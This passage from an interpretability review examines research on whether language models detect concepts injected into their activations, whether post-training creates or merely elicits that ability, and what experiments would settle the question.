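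Biderman and colleagues note that small models predict the loss of larger ones well, but that predicting more specific properties is harder. One attempt to forecast which passages a large model would memorise did better with early checkpoints of that model than with smaller, fully trained models, but even the early checkpoints weren't good enough. A method's error rate on a 100-million-parameter model may also be a poor guide to its error rate on an 8-billion-parameter one. Researchers could check by measuring the error rate at several sizes, with the same concepts removed from the pretraining data each time. If the method's rates of misses and false alarms stayed roughly constant from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, researchers would have some basis for using them at 8 billion.

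## Detecting concepts injected into the model's activations

Some tuned models can report that a researcher has altered their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this ability in Gemma 3 27B to a circuit that it describes as absent in base models, and identifies the stage of post-training that produces the ability. This is the most detailed claim of a new mechanism in an ordinary language model. The paper gives good evidence that the base model doesn't show the behaviour under the prompt used, but much weaker evidence that it lacks the circuit.

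### Injecting a concept and asking about it

The method, *concept injection*, comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Macar and colleagues use a version of it. To get a steering vector for bread, they record a model's activation on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activation for 100 other words. They then add this vector, at a chosen strength, to the residual stream at one layer while the model answers a question that doesn't mention bread.

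Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

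Naming the concept is less surprising than noticing the injection. Adding a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question, but it has no obvious connection to answering "yes" when asked about an injection. The two abilities also respond differently to the timing of the injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected concepts only while the model read the prompt. The model detected the injections about as often as when they continued through its answer, but it named the concept much less often.

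A high rate of "yes" after injection is weak evidence of detection by itself, because the injection might make the model say yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B. Injection made "yes" more likely when they asked about injected thoughts, but it had the same effect on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two effects correlated at 0.999.

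Researchers therefore compare injected trials with control trials, in which they inject nothing:

discrimination = share of injected trials with a reported thought − share of control trials with a reported thought

### Base and tuned models compared

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62 and had another language model judge the answers. The tuned model reported a thought on about 38% of injected trials and on none of the control trials. The base model did so on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials, depending on the injection strength, and on 42.3% of control trials. Without the control trials, the two models would have seemed about equally good at detecting injected concepts.

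The tuned model makes no false reports on control trials when the prompt uses the researchers' trial numbers, 1 to 10. Some higher numbers cause false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably makes the model claim to detect a thought about apples.

A general push towards "yes" can't fully explain the tuned model's success. The researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference in both directions. If detection depended on a single direction that promotes "yes", at most one of the two opposite injections could trigger it. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, both injections triggered detection 23.3% of the time.

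The prompt format may explain some of the base model's false reports. The base model received the conversation as plain text with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. The labels alone aren't responsible, because the tuned model had no false positives in plain text either. But the tuned model also began to report thoughts that weren't there when the researchers rewrote the conversation as a scene in a story, or as an exchange between characters called Alice and Bob. A base model continues any text as a document, and a document about an experiment on an AI's mind could plausibly include an AI that answers "yes". The 42% may therefore reflect how such a document tends to continue, and the base model's activations may still contain a usable sign of the injection.

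The injected concept does reach the base model's output. In one test, the researchers began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". According to a reply under the forum post *Mechanisms of introspective awareness*, both base and tuned models get better at naming the concept as the injection gets stronger. The base model fails only at telling injected trials from control trials.

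### Detection appears with preference training

Macar and colleagues ran the same test on OLMo-3.1-32B checkpoints from each training stage. The base and SFT checkpoints often reported thoughts on control trials. After DPO, these false reports almost disappeared and the model began to discriminate, with a score of +9.8 percentage points.

To find out which part of DPO matters, the researchers trained small additions to the model's weights on 5,000 preference pairs from OLMo's public data:

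| Starting model | Further training | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | DPO | +14.4 |
| SFT | Another loss that contrasts better and worse answers | +14.3 |
| Base | DPO | +8.4 |
| SFT | DPO with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| SFT | None | −11.5 |
| SFT | SFT on the better answers only | −13.5 |
| SFT | DPO with "better" and "worse" reversed | −21.8 |

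The contrast between a better and a worse answer seems to matter, since imitating the better answers didn't help. The base model also learned to discriminate without SFT.

The negative scores deserve more attention than the paper gives them. A score of −13.5 means the model reports a thought less often when one has been injected than when none has, so the injection does affect its answers. A likely cause is that strong injections can make a model repeat words or write nonsense, and the judge had instructions to count incoherent answers as "no".

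This rule could hide a real ability in a base model. Suppose the model outputs "yes" on 42% of control trials. After injection, 20% of its answers are incoherent, and half of the coherent ones are "yes". The measured rate is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so the model appears unable to distinguish injection trials from control trials, even though injection raised the rate of "yes" among coherent answers by 8 points. A tuned model with no false positives can also lose detections this way, but its score can't fall below zero. Scoring only coherent answers, or reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, would make the comparison fairer.

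### Almost any preference data will do

The content of the preference pairs hardly mattered. The researchers divided the pairs into eight domains, including maths, code, science and safety. When they left out one domain at a time, discrimination stayed between +8.3 and +14.2. When they trained on a single domain, it ranged from +3.8 for safety, which is barely distinguishable from zero, to +14.9 for multilingual data. Maths alone gave +7.8.

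Pairs of maths answers are unlikely to mention injected thoughts, so they can't have taught the model directly how to detect one. This fits the idea that a little training can elicit a mechanism the base model already has. The base model might have a signal that something is wrong with its activations, and almost any preference training might make it answer more carefully, so that the signal determines its answer. Similarly, 200 ordinary examples were enough to elicit the sycophancy circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

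But the same finding is consistent with fine-tuning having created the mechanism. Training a model to prefer one answer over another might teach it, for the first time, to check whether its internal state fits the context, whatever the topic. The training adjusted well over 100 million parameters, so it had ample capacity to create a new mechanism.

Elicitation would be more likely if most of the improvement in detection came within the first 50 of the 5,000 training pairs, which took 625 updates in total. The researchers could also run the same training on checkpoints from early in OLMo's pretraining. If DPO worked equally well on a checkpoint trained on very little text, the later base model's success would be poor evidence that it already had a detection mechanism.

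DPO worked less well on the Gemma base model. The best of three settings raised discrimination from −2.7 to +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's tuned model, so it closed about 18% of the gap. Macar and colleagues suggest that Google's post-training includes stages or data they couldn't reproduce. The small improvement is some evidence that Gemma's base model lacks part of the mechanism, but they tried only three settings, and changing the same setting in OLMo moved the result from +14.4 to −0.3.

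### Evidence carriers and gates

To find the circuit in the tuned Gemma model, the researchers replaced the output of each component after the injection, one at a time, with its average from runs without injection. Replacing the output of the MLP at layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its activations from an injected run into a control run. No single attention layer had much effect.

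They then used transcoders to describe what the MLPs compute. Two kinds of latent stood out:

- *Gates* promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and their activity falls as the researchers inject a concept vector more strongly, whether they add or subtract it. On a graph, this gives an upside-down V.
- *Evidence carriers* become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Many respond to particular concepts. Injecting "granite", for example, activates a latent for geological terms.

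In this account, an injected concept activates evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection. These carriers suppress gates at layer 45 and above that otherwise make the model answer "No" by default.

The researchers tested the account by exchanging latent activations between injected and control runs:

| Latents changed | Runs | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|
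| Up to 200 gates, set to control values | Injected | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Up to 200 gates, set to injected values | Control | About 0% | At most 25.1% |
| 441,000 carriers, set to control values | Injected | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| All carriers, set to injected values | Control | About 0% | About 10.5% |

The evidence for the gates is strong, because a small number of latents has a large effect in both directions. The carriers are a looser category. There are 441,000 of them, about 7% of the latents in the layers studied, so "evidence carrier" may just be a name for the ways a network responds to a disturbance. The carriers do affect the gates, though. Removing their response to the injection roughly doubled the main gate's activity, while removing the response of latents with little predicted influence on the gate barely changed it.

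In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a different circuit. They object that transcoders only approximate a model's computation, and that a language model used as a judge may grade free-form answers unreliably. In their task, the model names which of ten tokens received an injection, or answers "none", and they score only the first output token. In tuned versions of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, groups of 32 attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported an injection. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position.

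Macar and colleagues found that no individual head was critical, but a group of heads may still matter, as with sycophancy. The tasks also differ enough that both circuits could be real, in which case a base model could lack the gates at layer 45 and still detect injections through attention heads. Zou and colleagues report no results for base models. Their method would suit the comparison well because the same heads exist in the base and tuned versions of a model, so researchers wouldn't need a dictionary to match them.

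### From a weaker pattern to an absent circuit

Macar and colleagues repeated the component-by-component test on the Gemma base model and found that no component had a meaningful effect. The base model reports thoughts equally often with and without an injection, so there was no difference for any component to cause. It would give this result whether it had no circuit or a complete circuit whose output doesn't reach the answer. The test therefore adds almost nothing to the behavioural result, although Macar and colleagues take it as further support for the claim that post-training developed the circuit.

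Gate activity is better evidence, because researchers can measure it even if the model's answers don't depend on it. The paper describes the upside-down V in the base model as "substantially weaker" for the main gate and absent for a gate at layer 50. For another gate at layer 45, it describes the pattern as absent in the main text but substantially weaker in the appendix. The paper gives correlations for the tuned model but none for the base model, so readers have to judge the difference from graphs. A weaker pattern suggests that post-training strengthened something the base model had, which is a smaller claim than the abstract's.

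The base model's gates could show a weaker pattern even if they work the same way. The texts that most activate the main gate are ordinary sentences leading up to a "no", such as "can't say no" and "a resounding NO". A base model also has to predict "no" in such sentences, so it probably has a similar latent. On control trials, the tuned model always denied detecting a thought, while the base model did so at most 58% of the time. If the gate's activation tracks the probability of "No", it would start lower in the base model, so an injection that suppressed it in the same way would produce a smaller drop.

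Researchers could check this by putting several control trials, each with the answer "No", before the question. Once the base model outputs "No" on nearly all control trials, its gate should start closer to the tuned model's level. If an injection then doesn't suppress the gate, the link from carriers to gate is probably missing.

The researchers used transcoders trained on the tuned model for every version of Gemma. This also favours the novelty claim, because it can make the base model's gate look weaker than it is. Repeating the comparison with transcoders trained on the base model would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of transcoders.

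### How much tuned models hide

Tuned models can detect many more injections than they normally report. Macar and colleagues suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed Gemma's refusal direction. At an injection strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Removing a random direction didn't help. Removing the refusal direction also improved discrimination in four other models, though the average gain at this strength was negligible in OLMo.

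This change may have affected only how readily Gemma answers yes. The measure d′, which Laubrock used for negated statements, separates discrimination from a general readiness to answer yes. Gemma's d′ is about 1.8 after the ablation. Its d′ before the ablation depends on the exact false-positive rate, which is too low to measure well, but would be about 1.9 if the true rate were 0.1%. The unaltered model may therefore have had an equally good signal but a higher threshold for answering yes.

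The same reasoning somewhat supports the claim that DPO created something. The Gemma base model's d′ is about zero. If it had no signal and DPO only made it more reluctant to say yes, it would have said yes less often on both injected and control trials, and still wouldn't have told them apart. So post-training must have either created a signal or made the answer depend on one that the base model wasn't using.

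In another experiment, the researchers trained a single *bias vector* and added it to the output of the tuned model's MLP at layer 29. The training examples covered 400 concepts and included the correct answers for both injected and control trials. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points with no false positives. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it contains no information about which trials have an injection. That information has to come from the model's response to the injection, so this is a fairly clear case of elicitation.

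The vector's effect was narrow. It promotes "yes", and it lowered the model's detection rate from 36.3% to 16.1% on a related task, recognising when somebody else had written part of its earlier conversation. It also changed how Gemma detects injections. The main gate became inactive, and latents in the last few layers contributed more. A model can evidently detect injections without relying on this gate, so a base model that lacked it might still detect them if given a similar vector.

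Changing the prompt can have an equally large effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while it read the start of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explained how earlier activations can influence later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

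Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found the signal inside the model by applying its output matrix to the activations at each layer, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the final layers. Someone who read only the answers to the plain prompt would have missed this ability.

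No single prompt works for every model. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen reached up to 84% when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and padded the prompt with meaningless filler text. A base model that fails with one prompt may therefore succeed with another that nobody has tried on it.

### What base models have been given

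The tuned models received much more help than the base models:

| Method | Result in tuned models | Result in base models |
|---|---|---|
| Different wordings and dialogue formats | Seven wordings and six formats tested in Gemma | One wording and format reported |
| Informative document | "Yes" after injection rises from 0.3% to 39.9% in Qwen | Not reported |
| Removing the refusal direction | Detection rises from 10.8% to 63.8% in Gemma | Not reported |
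| Trained bias vector | Detection rises by about 75 points in Gemma | Not reported |
| DPO on generic preference pairs | +14.4 starting from the SFT version of OLMo | +8.4 in OLMo, +4.6 in Gemma |

Giving base models the same help might not be fair either. Several of these methods encourage a model that says "no" too often to say "yes", but the base models already say "yes" too often and need help avoiding false reports. In one prompt, Macar and colleagues told the tuned models that only 20% of trials contain an injection and asked them to be conservative. That prompt would be a natural one to try on the base model.

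The base model may also need a different injection layer. The researchers injected concepts into the Gemma base model at layer 37, chosen because it worked best in the tuned model. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the layer can matter. They altered the activations of one sentence out of nine and asked the OLMo 3 32B base model which one it was. The model was right 37.7% of the time with the injection at layer 6 and 89.6% of the time with it at layer 0. Chance is 11.1%, and the model received no worked examples.

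Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, had already found that OLMo-3.1-32B's base model could locate a disturbed sentence more often than chance. Every later checkpoint, including the SFT checkpoint, was right more than 95% of the time. The SFT checkpoint can therefore use information about a disturbance to choose a sentence, although it fails when Macar and colleagues ask it a yes-or-no question about an injected thought. The experiments used different disturbances, so the comparison isn't exact, but the results fit the idea that preference training mainly changed how the model answers yes-or-no questions about itself.

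Locating a disturbance is easier in some respects. The prompt asks which sentence changed and the researchers score only the digits 1 to 9, so a tendency to say yes can't affect the score. Rubin and colleagues point out that their experiment doesn't test yes-or-no detection, and they chose the best setting after trying many. The injection at layer 0 was also four times as large as a typical activation. Adding a vector of that size leaves the activation pointing almost entirely in the injected direction, so later layers may have received a garbled sentence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises the same doubt about detection in general, which may reflect sensitivity to irregularities rather than a representation of the model's own state.

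Some of the signal doesn't depend on learning. In a version of OLMo with random weights, a linear probe identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were still at chance, so the information was available long before the model used it to answer. The released base model did succeed later, but it had also been through midtraining, which may have contributed.

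A commenter on the forum post suggests that preference training adds a connection between representations the model already has and its reports. This is the most plausible reading of the current evidence. The base model has information about the disturbance and can use it in at least one task, but nobody has shown that the model can reliably use this information to answer yes or no. It is still unclear whether the missing part is a connection, a trigger or just a suitable prompt.

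### Tests that would settle more

Researchers could start, with little effort, by showing the base model eight earlier trials with correct answers, injecting concepts into four of them, and then testing it on a new concept. The examples would teach it what the question means and that "no" is often correct. They might also teach it to connect an existing signal of the injection to the answer, but they couldn't create that signal. As a control, the researchers could assign the eight answers at random. If the base model could tell trials with an injection from trials without one only when the examples had correct answers, it would have a usable signal.

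A trained bias vector would be a stronger test. Macar and colleagues could train one on the Gemma base model the same way they did on the tuned model, trying several layers for both the vector and the injection. If the base model then detected new concepts, that would be good evidence that it can already detect injections. If it didn't, the result would support the claim that the mechanism is new better than anything reported so far, because the same procedure works in the tuned model. Full fine-tuning would be harder to interpret. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning produced up to 95.5% detection, but such training could have built some of the mechanism.

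Transplanting layers between checkpoints would help locate what changed. OLMo is the better model for this because detection appears between its SFT and DPO checkpoints. Researchers could replace a block of layers in the DPO checkpoint with the same block from the SFT checkpoint and see whether the model still discriminates, then make the reverse swap. The weight copying used on the sycophancy heads was a smaller version of this test. If moving a few layers from the DPO checkpoint into the SFT checkpoint were enough to produce detection, researchers could put the same layers into the base model. Detection there would show that the base model's other layers already supply the signal the transplanted layers use.
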